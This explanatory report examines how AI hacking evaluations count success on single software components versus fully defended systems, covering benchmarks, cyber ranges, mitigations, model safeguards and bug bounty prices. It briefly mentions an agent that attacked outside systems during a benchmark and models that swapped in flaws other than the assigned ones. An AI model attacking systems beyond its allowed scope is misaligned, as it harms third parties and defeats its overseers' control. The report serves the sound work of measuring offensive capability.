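# Should tests of AI hacking ability count success against one component or only against a fully defended system?

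## What is being scored, and what layers does a defended system have?

AI developers, government institutes and specialist companies test whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and developers use the results to decide who may use a model and with what restrictions. The targets range from a single program with a known flaw to a simulated company network, which may or may not have someone defending it. A model can do well on the single program and make no progress on the network, so readers learn little from the claim that a model "can hack" unless they know the target.

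*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security-testing company Irregular, reports a 2026 result from tests it ran with OpenAI on one of OpenAI's models. The model found a flaw in the JavaScript engine of a common browser (the part that runs the program code in web pages) and used it to run code of its own. The testers had switched off the browser's content sandbox, a barrier that normally keeps such code away from the rest of the computer. A complete attack would have needed a further exploit to get through it. The model therefore completed one difficult part of breaking into a computer. How much credit that part deserves depends on what other defenses an attacker would have to get past.

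### From a flaw to an attack

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) defines a *vulnerability* in its *Advent Glossary* (2018) as "a weakness, or flaw, in software, a system or process". A vulnerability does no harm by itself. An *exploit* is the input or program an attacker uses to take advantage of the flaw, for instance to read a file or run code without permission. A *proof of concept* is an input that only triggers the flaw, often by crashing the program. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic noted in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026) that earlier benchmarks typically stopped at the proof of concept, which shows that an attacker can reach the bug but not whether anyone could do damage with it. Counting crashes therefore measures a different skill from counting working exploits, even on the same software.

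*Privilege* means what a user or program may do on a system. Code in a web page may draw on the screen but not open the documents folder; an office worker may open that folder but not install software on everyone else's machine; an administrator may do nearly anything. In most attacks, the attacker starts with little privilege and gains a lot. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) bases its scoring on this idea. Its benchmark contains 898 real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, in V8 (the JavaScript engine of Chrome and related browsers) and in the core of the Linux operating system. Each target holds a secret string, the "flag", which the model can read only by running code with privileges it should not have. To pass, the model must hand in the flag and must have used the intended vulnerability, not an easier one. A second AI system checks which vulnerability the model used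 by reading through its work.

A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no patch exists. An *N-day* is one that somebody has already disclosed or patched, N being the number of days since. The same flaw can go from being a zero-day to being an N-day. For example, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 found a set of flaws in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147. Mozilla, the browser's maker, fixed all of them in Firefox 148, and Anthropic then used them to test whether its models could write exploits for known bugs. A zero-day test covers both finding the flaw and exploiting it, whereas an N-day test usually gives the model the flaw at the start. An N-day exploit is useless against a company that has installed the patch, but against one that is months behind on patching, it may serve an attacker as well as a zero-day would.

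In software engineering, a *mitigation* is a protection built into software that makes a flaw harder to exploit without removing it. (The NCSC glossary uses the word more loosely, for any step that reduces a risk.) One common mitigation, address space layout randomisation, puts a program's code and data at unpredictable places in memory so that an attacker does not know where to find them. Another, the stack canary, is a secret value placed next to sensitive data. If the value has changed, something has overwritten memory it should not have touched. Wang and colleagues made such protections switchable so that they could run the same vulnerability with a given mitigation on or off.

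The *sandbox*, a closed compartment in which code runs with few privileges, causes the most confusion of any mitigation because a modern browser may have two. V8 has its own sandbox, which Cheng and colleagues describe as walling off the memory where a page's JavaScript objects live. A second one, the content or process sandbox, surrounds the whole process that runs the page and limits what that process may do to the computer. Cheng and colleagues compare defeating the inner sandbox and running any code in the V8 process to having something like control over an entire browser tab, but a model that has done this does not yet control the computer. The phrase "sandbox escape" in a test result may refer to either barrier, and Irregular's browser case concerned only the outer one.

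To get through several barriers, an attacker needs an *exploit chain*, a sequence of exploits that each get past one layer of protection. A model's score on one link is a poor guide to its success on the whole chain. If a chain has three links and a model succeeds at each half the time, it completes the chain in one attempt out of eight, provided that success on one link is independent of success on the others. In real attacks, the odds may be higher because a model that is good at one link is probably good at others, and an attacker can often try again or look for another way around. The odds may also be lower because a failed attempt may alert the defenders and prevent another try.

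### What a company puts in the way

Most company security is based on *defence in depth*, which means protecting a system with several layers so that the failure of one does not expose the whole. The glossary entry *defense-in-depth* of NIST, the US standards institute, describes it as a strategy that combines people, technology and operations to create "variable barriers across multiple layers and missions of the organization". Oman's national definition, collected in Fraunhofer's *Defence in Depth*, focuses on guarding against the failure of a single component. EBSCO's *Defense in depth (computing)* emphasises that layers slow an attacker down, giving the defenders time to notice and respond. A test can easily overlook this second purpose. A barrier that delays an attacker for ten hours is much more valuable if somebody is watching.

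Patching is the most basic layer. A company that installs updates promptly stops attackers from using N-days, but they can still use zero-days, configuration mistakes and stolen passwords. Identity and access controls address stolen passwords by determining who may log in, how they prove who they are, and what each account may access. Many companies keep the accounts and permissions for Windows machines in a directory called Active Directory, and whoever controls it controls much of the company's network. Network segmentation uses firewalls to divide the network into zones, so that a compromised laptop in the sales office cannot connect directly to the research servers. Endpoint protection is software on individual machines that looks for malicious behaviour and blocks it.

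Monitoring and incident response are handled by people or, increasingly, AI systems. Machines across the network send records of their activity to a security operations centre, where staff investigate unusual activity. They can disconnect a machine, disable an account, or close the route an attacker was about to take. A person or AI system that does this during an attack is an *active defender*. This is the only layer on the list where defenders can change their plan in response to what the attacker does.

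Few test environments contain all of this. One of the fullest public examples is Zero Energy, a *cyber range* (a simulated computer network for practising or testing attacks and defences) that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built to resemble a company doing sensitive research. It had most of the layers that a careful company would have. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists protections including separate Active Directory structures for the corporate, management and research parts of the company, single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection. The range had no security operations centre and no incident response, human or AI. AISI had also turned off a group of Windows protections, one of which guards stored credentials, because they worked badly inside the simulation, and the machines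 lacked patches from September 2026 onwards.

A *hardened target* is a system with current patches, a configuration that follows good security practice, and its normal protections on. Systems can be hardened to different degrees, which makes reports that use the word difficult to compare. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI found that the same model compromised the Zero Energy range, whose services AISI also calls hardened. The two findings are compatible, since the testers used different systems and presumably different ideas of what "fully" requires, but they would seem contradictory to a reader who knew only that both targets were called hardened.

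### Kinds of target, from a single part to a whole organisation

The table orders the main kinds of target by how much of a real attack the model has to carry out.

| Target | What the model has to get past | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Component with protections removed | The vulnerability itself | Whether the exploit survives the usual mitigations |
| Component with protections on | The vulnerability and the component's own mitigations | The other barriers in the finished product |
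| Complete chain against a shipping product | Every barrier in the product as customers receive it | What the attacker could do next in a company's network |
| Network without defenders | Several machines, accounts and zones, plus any automated protections | Whether anybody would have noticed and stopped it |
| Defended network | All of that, with an active defender responding | Real staff, old equipment, everyday disorder |
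| Live organisation | Whatever that organisation has | Whether the result carries over to other organisations |

The first two are *component tests*, in which the model attacks one piece of software or solves one isolated task. Many capture-the-flag exercises, a format borrowed from hacking competitions, are also component tests. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained why AISI was moving away from them. He said the typical exercise runs on at most a handful of Linux machines, all visible to one another on the network. It has few false leads, requires little scouting, and rarely includes good defensive monitoring. It also leaves out the tedious parts of a real intrusion because competitors would find them boring, but he thought those parts were probably where models get stuck. AISI planned ranges with different operating systems, firewalls between zones, and clues in one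 part of the network that help in another.

Success can mean rather different things on two targets of the same kind. AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, and its Zero Energy range both count as networks without defenders. The Last Ones simulates a small and weakly defended company, whereas Zero Energy, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), has stronger controls. The designers of the older ranges also planted a weak path for the attacker to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a network with no intentionally planted route, whose security design had been reviewed.

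Much also depends on the *starting position*, the access and information the attacker has at the outset. Ghanem said that AISI's ranges, at the time of his talk, assumed the attacker was already inside the network, because there are many ways to get in and the institute wanted to know what a model would do next. That choice is reasonable, but success on such a range does not show that a model can break in. Testers also differ in how they give credit. *End-to-end compromise* means reaching the final objective from the starting position without skipping steps. A *milestone score* gives credit for the steps the model completed, whether or not it reached the end. Ghanem wanted milestone scores because a pass-or-fail result hides how far the model got, and a model that stalls at the last step is more worrying than one that stalls at the first.

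The table is not ordered by difficulty. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. A model that could not defeat a single browser mitigation can still break into a live organisation that has left a password exposed. Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*, an early taxonomy, distinguishes capabilities, which are what the attacker can do, such as finding a flaw, writing an exploit or staying undetected, from domains, which are the environments and obstacles in which the attacker does it. Every test score depends on both, so a high score may reflect a strong model or an easy target.

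### The model's safeguards and the target's defences

The protections described so far are on the system under attack. Developers also put protections on the model, and reports on these tests use much the same words for both. A model's *safeguards* include training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring what users do with it, and setting tighter limits for suspicious accounts. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber "jailbreaks" (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions), compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI can also make the model refuse a wider range of requests from users the company flags as potentially high-risk.

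Capability tests usually switch these safeguards off, because otherwise a model that refuses to write an exploit would get the same score as one that cannot. Wang and colleagues disabled safeguards in their main experiments to find the limit of the models' capability. AISI did the same on Zero Energy and warned that its results do not reflect performance in public use. Safeguards can also fail (on OpenAI's own figures, about one jailbreak request in twelve got past Astra's refusals), and a developer deciding how strong to make them needs to know what would happen if they did. The strength of the safeguards is a separate measurement. AISI assessed safeguards alongside benchmark tests and cyber ranges when it evaluated GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

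Results "with safeguards off" and "with the sandbox off" mean different things. Removing the model's safeguards doesn't weaken the target, so the result is a fair measure of the model's ability against that target, though it overstates what an ordinary customer could get the model to do. Removing the browser's sandbox does weaken the target, so the result no longer shows that the model could break the product people use.

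### Why a test result can change how a developer treats a model

Large developers publish safety frameworks with *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. One of the cybersecurity levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is "Critical". GPT-6 Astra, unveiled on 3 September 2026, was the first model to reach that level, and Mathrubhumi (2026) reported that OpenAI delayed public access and tightened internal containment as a result. AISI published its Zero Energy results in December and said they supported OpenAI's view that both GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, meet the threshold (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

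A threshold describes an ability, which developers can only infer from tests. To do so, they need a *counting rule* that defines which test results count towards the threshold. Irregular's browser exploit would count under a rule that accepts component tests with protections removed, but not under one that requires a complete exploit chain against the shipping product. The choice of rule may therefore change the developer's obligations, even though the model's ability is the same.

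## What does a test on one component measure, and what changes when its protections are restored?

Most public scores for AI hacking come from component tests. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks for *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), and most of them test the model against a single program or puzzle. What the model must do to pass varies widely, from finding a hidden word to taking control of a browser engine whose protections are running. To interpret a score, a reader needs to know what the testers gave the model, what it had to produce, and how they checked the result.

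### Hidden strings and crashes

In a capture-the-flag task, the testers hide a secret string in a small system with a weakness, and the model passes by finding the string. AISI sorts its large set of these tasks into four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. The score is the average success rate on a single attempt. Cybench, a public set, has 40 tasks from four competitions for human professionals.

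The best models now score so close to the maximum on many of these sets that their scores no longer distinguish them. Testers call such benchmarks *saturated*. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic offered only to selected defenders in April 2026, both scored perfectly on Cybench. According to *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's April system card, the company considers Cybench no longer informative about its strongest models. OpenAI retired its own capture-the-flag set for the same reason, along with CVE-Bench, a set of web applications with known flaws, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Capture-the-flag scores are therefore good evidence that current models can solve small, self-contained problems, but they're of little use for comparing the top models.

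CyberGym is closer to real software, with 1,507 historical vulnerabilities from open-source projects. The model gets a description of a flaw and must write an input that crashes the program. The crash counts only if the patched version does not crash on the same input. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51% and Mythos Preview 83%. By June 2026, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI built for security work, had reached 85.6%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*.

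Those scores leave less room for improvement than they seem to. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the intended flaw. It also found the instructions unclear about whether the model must crash the program through that flaw and no other, as the test requires. When any crash counts, the best models succeed more than 95% of the time. Epoch AI therefore suspects that CyberGym is essentially saturated, and Anthropic has dropped it from its reports. Even a perfect score would show only that a model can crash the programs through the intended flaws.

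### From a crash to a working exploit

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far a model gets in turning a known bug into control of the program, using 41 vulnerabilities in V8. For each one, the model receives the vulnerable source code, a short description of the bug, the patch that fixed it, and ready-made builds of V8. It does not receive an input that triggers the bug, so it has to work one out from the patch.

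The score consists of 16 "flags" in five tiers. In this benchmark, flags are abilities that the model must demonstrate, not secret strings. In the lowest tier, the model gets the engine to run the faulty code. In the second, it makes the engine crash or otherwise misbehave. In the third, it gains limited control over memory inside V8's own sandbox, and in the fourth, it gains control over memory outside that sandbox. In the top tier, it redirects the program and runs code of its choice (*arbitrary code execution*). A grading program sets random challenges that a genuine exploit can pass and repeats them under different conditions, so a model gains nothing by claiming success or by reusing a value that happened to work once.

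ExploitBench tests one component, V8, with its normal protections on. Lee and Brumley used default release builds with the inner sandbox enabled. OpenAI points out that the target is still not a complete Chrome browser, so even a top-tier exploit has not been tested against the outer sandbox.

In May 2026, nearly all of the nine models that Lee and Brumley tested could reach the faulty code on nearly every bug, and most could cause some crashes. Only Mythos Preview reached the top tier in the main experiment, running its own code on 18 of the 41 bugs. GPT-5.5 did so on one bug when Lee and Brumley ran it through OpenAI's coding tool instead of their standard set-up. Mythos Preview's successes were also fairly reliable, which matters to an attacker who may get only one try. Cheng and colleagues describe a bug for which the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time, whereas Mythos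 Preview's worked almost every time.

Less than four months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the benchmark as saturated. OpenAI ran five attempts per bug and gave full marks if any of them ended in code execution, so the score does not mean that every attempt succeeded. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 counts each run separately, and 222 of 410 ended in a full exploit. Because the scoring methods differ, these two figures don't show how far apart the models are.

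OpenAI also suspects that Astra had an unfair advantage, because the bugs are old enough that its training data may have included information about them. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the bug it had been given, then recalled a different historical flaw and exploited that instead. To check how much this kind of recall helped, OpenAI collected 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. On these newer bugs, Astra scored 39.0% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 11.5%, according to the launch figures reproduced in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Part of the drop from 100% may come from scoring, since OpenAI describes the newer results as code-execution rates and may have counted attempts differently. The lower figure is still the better guide to what Astra can do with an unfamiliar bug. It may understate the model's ability,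 because Astra found two zero-days in V8 during the test and used them in its exploits.

ExploitGym covers more kinds of software and gives no credit for partial progress. Of its original 898 tasks, 520 concern ordinary programs, 185 concern V8 and 193 concern the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Wang and colleagues give the model the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but normally not the patch. A CyberGym task would have required the model to produce that crash itself. The model then has two hours to turn the crash into code execution, with the switchable protections off by default.

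Requiring a model to use the assigned flaw lowers its score considerably. GPT-5.5 captured 210 secret strings, but only 120 of them through the assigned flaw. Mythos Preview captured 226, including 157 through the assigned flaw. In the remaining cases, the model usually noticed a more useful flaw nearby and switched to it. Switching spoils a controlled comparison but would still help an attacker, so the official scores understate how often these models broke into the target.

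Not every task can be solved. The benchmark's designers told Epoch AI that they believe 60–70% of the flaws permit code execution when the protections are off. Some failures on solvable tasks had little to do with skill. Claude Opus 4.7 often stopped early after deciding a flaw was unexploitable, and GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds.

The current version of ExploitGym has 869 tasks and runs offline, which makes it harder for an agent to attack outside systems, as one did in the Hugging Face incident. According to noze, Astra scores 42.4%, compared with 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. If 60–70% of the 869 tasks are solvable, Astra has solved about 60–70% of the solvable ones. ExploitGym still separates the leading models, but it leaves less room for improvement than a score of 42% suggests.

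### The same bugs with protections on

Wang and colleagues also tested what the protections do by taking every task that a model had solved with them off and running it again with standard ones on. The table adds up the results of all seven models, so a bug that several models solved counts several times.

| Target | Protections restored | Solved with protections off | Still solved with them on | Drop |
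|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | Unpredictable memory layout, stack canaries | 246 | 37 | 85% |
| V8 | Unpredictable memory layout, V8's inner sandbox | 87 | 20 | 77% |
| Linux kernel | Unpredictable memory layout, limits on what ordinary users can reach in the kernel | 36 | 12 | 67% |
| All | | 369 | 69 | 81% |

The protections stopped about four in five exploits, but they affected some models far more than others. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Chinese model GLM-5.1 had a total of 38 successes with the protections off and none with them on. GPT-5.4 fell from 54 to 3 and GPT-5.5 from 120 to 21. Mythos Preview had the most successes overall in both settings, with 157 unprotected and 45 protected. Its lead over GPT-5.5 grew from about 30% to more than 100% when the protections were restored. But on the Linux kernel, GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos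 Preview in both settings, with 22 successes against 12 unprotected and 8 against 3 protected.

The 81% figure probably overstates how much these protections would hinder a determined attacker. Each model had a single attempt at each task. A model that got lucky the first time might have failed the second time even if nothing had changed, and Wang and colleagues did not retest it on the tasks it had failed. The two-hour limit probably also makes the protections look more effective, because an exploit that has to get past more obstacles presumably takes longer to write. When Mythos Preview had six hours per task instead, with the protections off, it kept solving new tasks well after the two-hour mark.

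Lee and Brumley object to the unprotected setting altogether, arguing that switching off mitigations that real products use will "change the capability being measured". In their tests, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could often gain some control inside V8's sandbox but mostly lacked the separate skill of getting out of it. A test without the sandbox doesn't require that skill, so it makes these models look much closer to a model that has it.

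ExploitGym's results support this objection. On V8 with the protections off, Mythos Preview solved 38 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 27, which looks like a modest difference in ability. With the protections on, they solved 17 and 3. ExploitBench uses a different selection of V8 bugs and a different grader, and its main experiment produced a similarly wide gap, 18 bugs against none. The unprotected scores are therefore a poor basis for judging which model threatens a real browser, since two independent tests show a wide gap with the protections on and the unprotected test shows only a modest one.

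Tests without the usual protections can still answer other questions. Lee and Brumley accept that ExploitGym's way of checking for code execution suits a study of how many bugs give an attacker any kind of foothold. An unprotected test can also show that a model has acquired part of a skill before it acquires the rest, although the warning may come late. According to Cheng and colleagues, the strongest models in February 2026 could barely write exploits in simulations with most defences off. By May, the same researchers were reporting that Mythos Preview could build complete exploits for some of the world's most widely used software.

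Even with protections on, ExploitGym's V8 tasks lack the browser's outer sandbox because they run the engine as a standalone program. In one of the tasks, GPT-5.4 turned an apparently harmless bug report into a working exploit, but the exploit failed when Wang and colleagues restored the protections. They conclude that modern mitigations remain a meaningful barrier to taking over a full browser.

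### Anthropic's Firefox tests

Anthropic's best-known component test, built on the patched Firefox 147 flaws, has the same gap. The model receives 50 categories of crash and inputs that cause them, and must work out which could lead to an exploit. The model passes if it reads a secret and copies it to another folder, which ordinary JavaScript cannot do. It gets half marks for a specific kind of partial control over the processor.

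The target is Firefox's JavaScript engine, running in a container that imitates the part of the browser that handles web pages. Anthropic says this environment lacks the browser's process sandbox and "other defense-in-depth mitigations".

Scores on this test rose quickly in 2026. In April, Mythos Preview scored 84% and Opus 4.6 scored 15.2%, according to *Firefox 147*, a summary of Anthropic's results. By September, Mythos 5.1 produced a full exploit in 245 of 250 attempts, or 98%. Its predecessor, Mythos 5, did so in 221 and the smaller Claude Opus 5 in 131. Anthropic has since replaced Mythos 5.1 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), but a newer model could score at most two percentage points higher.

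Each category gets five attempts, and the model may choose among the crashes it has been given, so the 245 exploits don't represent 245 different break-ins, or even 50. In the April test, Mythos Preview's successes relied on four distinct bugs and Opus 4.6's on only one. The score may therefore largely reflect how reliably a model recognises and exploits a few promising flaws. That skill is useful to an attacker but narrower than the ability to exploit whatever flaw is available.

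The same model's results on ExploitBench give some idea of how much the missing protections reduce success. In the September tests, Mythos 5.1 wrote a full exploit in 98% of its attempts on Firefox's engine without the surrounding defences, and in 54% of its attempts on V8 with the engine's defences on. The two tests use different engines and different bugs, so the difference does not cleanly measure the effect of the defences, but it fits the pattern in ExploitGym.

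Anthropic has another internal test in which the model must find the flaw as well as exploit it. It gives the model about 830 entry points into 228 fully patched open-source projects, with no hints about where a vulnerability might be. Grades run from 0.2 for causing a memory error to 1.0 for taking control of the program's execution. Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 all caused at least a memory error in 79–80% of attempts, so grading only the discovery of flaws would barely have distinguished them. But Mythos 5.1 earned the top grade on 17 targets, Mythos 5 on 13 and Opus 5 on 4.

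OpenAI tested the barriers themselves in an exercise called Sandbox Bench. It gave models 22 challenges based on the kinds of software it uses to contain or filter untrusted material: environments that run code, programs that read files, and proxies that control outgoing network traffic. Nearly all of the flaws were zero-days. Astra beat 10 of the targets and GPT-5.6 Sol beat one. OpenAI says its security does not depend on these particular layers, because containers, operating systems and virtual machines are behind them. The result is a good reason not to rely on any one barrier, but it doesn't measure how likely a model is to get through several in a row.

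### OpenAI's attacks on a browser and an operating system

OpenAI's strongest evidence about Astra came from long attacks on complete, widely used products. Its experts asked Astra to find unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating-system kernel and to turn them into working exploits. They gave it source code, software builds, common research tools and web access. Astra ran at a very high reasoning setting and could divide the work among up to 64 helper agents.

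The experts supervised the runs for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to suggest ideas or influence the direction of the research. Normally, a human researcher working with an AI model would point it towards a promising part of the software and stop it from wasting time on dead ends. OpenAI removed that help to find out what the model could do alone.

After 29 hours, Astra had a chain of exploits that ran code outside the browser's sandbox. The experts then discovered that the build it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the official stable version. They asked Astra to adapt its work to that version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. OpenAI reports that in the finished attack, opening a web page file in the browser was enough to run Astra's commands on the computer. Neither the Firefox test nor ExploitBench can show a complete exploit chain like this against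 a released product.

The specialists set out to test a hardened browser, but had to correct the test halfway through because they noticed that some of the browser's defences were missing. If they had stopped at 29 hours, they would have reported a success against software that nobody uses in that form, and readers could not have known whether the same attack would work with all the defences in place.

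In this case the success did carry over, after 12 more hours of work, whereas restoring protections in ExploitGym eliminated most of the successes. Several differences probably contributed. Astra is a much stronger model than those in the ExploitGym comparison, had many hours instead of two, and already had a working chain to modify. OpenAI has also not disclosed which protections were missing, and they may have been minor. The browser result shows that a capable model with enough time can overcome a mitigation with extra work, but not how much work a different mitigation would add.

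Astra needed less time for the operating system. Within 12 hours it had a working exploit that took it from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened machine. The attack was local, so the attacker must already be able to run programs on the machine. OpenAI's announcement of 1 September describes a combination of several flaws, but the system card, published two days later, attributes the finished exploit to one.

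These tests informed OpenAI's decision to rate Astra's cyber ability as Critical. They are hard for anyone else to assess because OpenAI withheld the names of the products, their exact configurations and how the exploits work, since users may not yet have the patches. OpenAI also describes only one browser and one operating system, and gives no success rate over repeated attempts. The results show that Astra can do this, but not how often it would succeed against other products of similar quality.

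### Irregular's results

Irregular tested the same model on many more targets, in three suites. Its Atomic Challenges are 22 small, well-defined tasks. CyScenarioBench has ten longer operations in which the model must plan, carry out several stages and recover from its mistakes. FrontierCyber has 226 challenges involving current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Irregular gives the model an objective that Irregular can verify, such as changing a particular message on a phone, and the model must work out how to achieve it. The table shows average success rates for the first two suites and the share of challenges solved for FrontierCyber.

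| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra more than doubled its predecessor's success rate on the multi-stage scenarios and completed nine of the ten at least once. In June, the best score that Epoch AI listed for this suite was 36.7%, for Anthropic's Mythos 5. On the small tasks, the two models are close together, and Astra solved 20 of the 22 at least once. An evaluator who had only the small-task results would have concluded that little had changed. Astra's ability to avoid detection barely changed, which suggests that a model can get better at exploitation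 without getting better at stealth.

Astra solved 86 challenges on real products, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The successes included serious zero-days. In one widely used cloud database, Astra found a way for someone without an account to read and change any data. On an up-to-date phone, it found that an app with permission to read text messages could also alter or delete them. But most of the Medium and Hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any of the seven Elite ones. Irregular had graded the challenges by predicted difficulty, but both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones.

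Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, whereas OpenAI reported a complete browser chain. Much of the apparent conflict arises because they tested different targets. Irregular's browser challenge had the content sandbox turned off, so it could not have produced a complete chain. OpenAI's experts made the official release the final target. Irregular also does not define "fully hardened", so it is unclear whether OpenAI's browser would have qualified.

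The resources may also have differed. OpenAI concentrated on a few targets and gave Astra source code, web access, dozens of helper agents and, in the browser test, 41 hours in total. Irregular spread its evaluations over hundreds of challenges and ran them without public internet access. Some of its targets appear to have been harder to inspect. On the phone, for example, Astra had to reconstruct how the relevant parts of the system worked before attacking them.

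Seven failures are also weak evidence that a model cannot do something. If Astra had a one-in-five chance of solving each Elite challenge, and the challenges were independent, it would still fail all seven about a fifth of the time. OpenAI's success came from a few runs that the company selected and described itself. Most plausibly, Astra can sometimes break a well-defended product when it has plenty of time and help, but cannot yet do so reliably across many such products. Irregular could test this by giving Astra the same browser release that OpenAI used, with the sandbox on, and repeating the attempt enough times to calculate a success rate.

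## What do exploit prices say about parts and complete chains?

Software companies publish prices for some of the achievements that AI tests measure. They offer *bug bounties*, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws in their products, and several large programmes list separate amounts for a flaw in one component and for a working exploit chain. If those amounts roughly reflect the work involved, an evaluator could use the gap between them to judge how far a component result falls short of a complete attack. The gap is large in every programme described here, but the work involved is only one of the reasons for it.

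### What the programmes pay

For attacks that begin when someone opens a malicious page in Safari, Apple pays up to $10,000 for running code inside the process that handles the page, up to $300,000 if the attack also escapes that process's sandbox, and up to $1 million if it reaches the kernel. If the targets had been Safari, success on ExploitBench or Anthropic's Firefox test would have earned at most $10,000, as would Irregular's browser exploit, which worked with the content sandbox off. The browser chain that GPT-6 Astra built for OpenAI would have qualified for up to $300,000.

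These amounts come from a revision that Apple announced in October 2025 and put into effect the next month. It doubled the top award to $2 million, for a chain that takes over a phone without its owner doing anything (a *zero-click* attack), and raised the award for a chain that needs one click from $250,000 to $1 million. Apple said the only system-level attacks on iPhones it sees in real use come from commercial spyware, whose exploit chains "cost millions of dollars to develop", and it wanted outside researchers to study such attacks. Apple still pays for parts that nobody can link together, but it pays less for them.

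Apple also built "Target Flags" into its operating systems. A researcher captures a flag by showing a particular degree of control, such as reading and writing memory or running code, and Apple bases the payment on the flag. ExploitBench grades AI models in much the same way, so Apple's payments and an AI model's test score can reflect similar steps.

The fullest public price table for Chrome exploits is an older one in Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which dates from August 2024 according to Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ*. Google offered up to $55,000 for a working exploit inside the renderer, the process that handles a web page, and up to $250,000 for an exploit that escaped the sandbox from a renderer the attacker already controlled. A researcher who supplied both could collect up to $305,000. For Android phones, Google offered up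 to $15,000 in early 2025 for a report of one critical flaw and up to $1 million for the best chain.

| Product and date of terms | Maximum for a part | Maximum for a chain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safari, November 2025 | $10,000 (code runs in the page's process) | $300,000 (escapes the sandbox) | 30 |
| Safari, November 2025 | $10,000 (code runs in the page's process) | $1,000,000 (reaches the kernel) | 100 |
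| Chrome, August 2024 | $55,000 (code runs in the page's process) | $305,000 (escapes the sandbox) | 5.5 |
| Chrome, August 2024 | $7,000 (flaw shown, no exploit) | $305,000 (escapes the sandbox) | 44 |
| Android, January 2025 | $15,000 (critical flaw, no exploit needed) | $1,000,000 (best chain) | 67 |

The first and third rows describe nearly the same step, escaping the page's process after gaining the ability to run code in it. Apple pays 30 times as much for the longer attack, and Google paid 5.5 times as much. Safari's sandbox may be harder to escape than Chrome's, but probably not by enough to explain a difference that large.

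### Why the gap does not measure work alone

Apple says it pays for the outcome a researcher demonstrates, regardless of the route, so a chain that took a week to build earns as much as one that took a year if both achieve the same outcome. The payments therefore partly reflect how much each outcome would harm Apple's customers, and an attacker who controls the kernel can do far more harm than one confined to a web page.

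Conditions that component tests rarely measure, such as where the attacker starts and whether their access lasts, can also double the price of a chain. For reaching the iPhone's kernel, Apple pays up to $500,000 if the attacker already has a malicious app on the phone, $1 million if the victim must open a web page, and $2 million if the victim doesn't have to do anything (a zero-click attack). Google's early-2025 terms doubled the payment for a zero-click attack on the Titan M, a security chip in its Pixel phones, from $500,000 to $1 million if the attacker also gained lasting access.

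Reliability is another such condition. Under Google's Android terms, a payment depends partly on how reliable the exploit is, how many devices it works on, and whether the victim could notice the attack. An exploit that works one time in five could earn full marks under OpenAI's scoring of ExploitBench, but a buyer would pay less for it than for a reliable one.

Some price differences reflect what the software maker wants to learn. Apple adds 50% for flaws that exist only in beta software, because it can fix them before most customers get the software. An attacker would usually prefer a flaw in software already in use. Apple also pays just $5,000 for a sandbox escape demonstrated only on Macs. Mac escapes may be easier to build, but spyware makers' interest in phones probably explains much of the low price.

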